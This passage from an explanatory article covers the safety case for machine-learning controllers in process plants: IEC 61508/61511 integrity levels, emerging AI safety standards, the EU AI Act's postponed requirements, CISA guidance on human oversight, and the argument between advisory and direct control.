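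The multiplication is valid only if the protective system is no more likely to fail when it is needed than at other times. A thermocouple shared with the controller would violate this condition, so the protective system needs its own. The controller can also create a danger that the protective system wasn't designed for. For example, shutting off the feed at 365 K may be too late if the controller has let unreacted feed build up in a cold reactor. Engineers therefore have to consider every action the learned controller could take, including ones no previous controller would have taken.

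### The safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both grade protective functions by safety integrity level. A level 1 function fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times the plant needs it. Each higher level, up to 4, is ten times stricter. The three rows of the table correspond to the best performance within levels 3, 2 and 1.

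IEC 61511 also limits the reliability that engineers can claim for an ordinary controller. Unless they have built it to the standard, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This applies to PI controllers too, so a learned controller in the same role needs no better figure. But the rule doesn't show that a learned controller achieves that figure. Showing this from its operating record would take 34 years without a dangerous failure. The current compilation of all parts of IEC 61511 is IEC's *Functional safety* (June 2026).

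The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to the IEC's 2026 entry for the third edition, voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and the edition is still in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Among other changes, the new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and adds requirements on the independence of the people who check a system's safety.

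The new edition sorts AI into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check class I software under existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but suitable additional methods exist. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard alone will cover class I, and it will cover class II together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software. A large neural-network policy would probably belong to class II or III.

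These restrictions apply to AI that performs a safety function, which the reactor's learned controller doesn't do. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes three cases: AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, which is the arrangement at the reactor.

The report also lists reasons why learned software is hard to check, including limited test coverage and the lack of a specification written in advance. An engineer can compare a PI controller's code with the formula it should implement, but the specification for a learned component is, as the National Academies put it, a set of training examples. If the historian has no data on overheating, the specification does not cover overheating.

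TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will set requirements rather than only give information. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for all three cases, for use alongside the existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026.

### European law

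Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs, a risk that arises when a controller learns from records of its own actions.

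These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products under the EU's product-safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Equivalent requirements for machinery are due in the machinery regulation by that same date. Annex III's infrastructure list doesn't mention chemical production, so it could cover a power station's controller but not the stirred reactor's.

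The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The accompanying explanation says the first part excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as optimisation or automation. A controller that saves steam therefore has no safety function, but it could still qualify under the second part if its failure would endanger people. It is debatable whether a failure endangers anyone when an independent protective system backs up the controller.

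Controllers already in lawful use before these dates get a grace period. Other units of the same type and model can still enter service without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It may be hard to say whether retraining a learned controller counts as a significant design change.

### The December 2025 guidance

The most specific official advice for plants is voluntary guidance from CISA and its partner agencies in the US, Australia and five other countries. The agencies warn that good sensor data are hard to collect across a large plant, especially for safety-related edge cases. They also warn of model drift, their term for the loss of accuracy under distribution shift.

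The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses. Such evidence is particularly useful for sensor faults, because an operator can't detect a faulty thermocouple by checking the AI's output against that same thermocouple.

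The guidance is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. Its reason is that AI can invent plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. The concern about reliability also applies to a small valve-control policy, which doesn't invent text but can respond confidently to a reading unlike anything in its training data.

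### Advice or direct control?

The guidance does not forbid direct control, but its caution supports those who would limit machine learning to giving advice. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues more generally that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications has sharply limited the technology's economic benefits and will continue to do so. Advice can be valuable by itself, as Evonik reports steam savings from COMPAS, which leaves every final decision to an operator.

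Advice is safer only if the operator can judge it. An operator who receives one new temperature setpoint per shift has time to compare it with the feed analysis and past practice. A controller that acts every three minutes would produce 480 recommendations a day, and most people would soon approve them without checking. The National Academies cite studies of robots in which human monitoring broke down as tasks became more complex and each person supervised more machines.

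The case for direct control rests on installations that already work. For example, Yokogawa's controller ran a distillation column for almost a year, and the learned controller in the cooling trials ran within fixed limits in two buildings. Supporters can also fairly argue that no plant tests a new PI controller for 340 years before trusting it.

These records show that learned control can be useful and doesn't fail constantly, but they are too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. Even if the year on the distillation column included no dangerous failures, the true rate could be as high as three a year at 95% confidence. For the cooling trials, which add up to about three months of learned control, the limit is about twelve a year. Engineers accept a PI controller with a short local record because they can work out its response to a fault by hand and because thousands of similar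 loops have run for decades, but neither is yet true of a learned policy.

Direct control is easiest to defend where the plant would stay safe even if the controller always chose the worst action its limits allow. An office cooling system can often meet this condition. The stirred reactor meets it only if its protective system can handle the most reactive feed while a valve is stuck at its lowest permitted opening. Engineers can check that with a heat balance and a test of the shut-off valve, without knowing how the controller decides.
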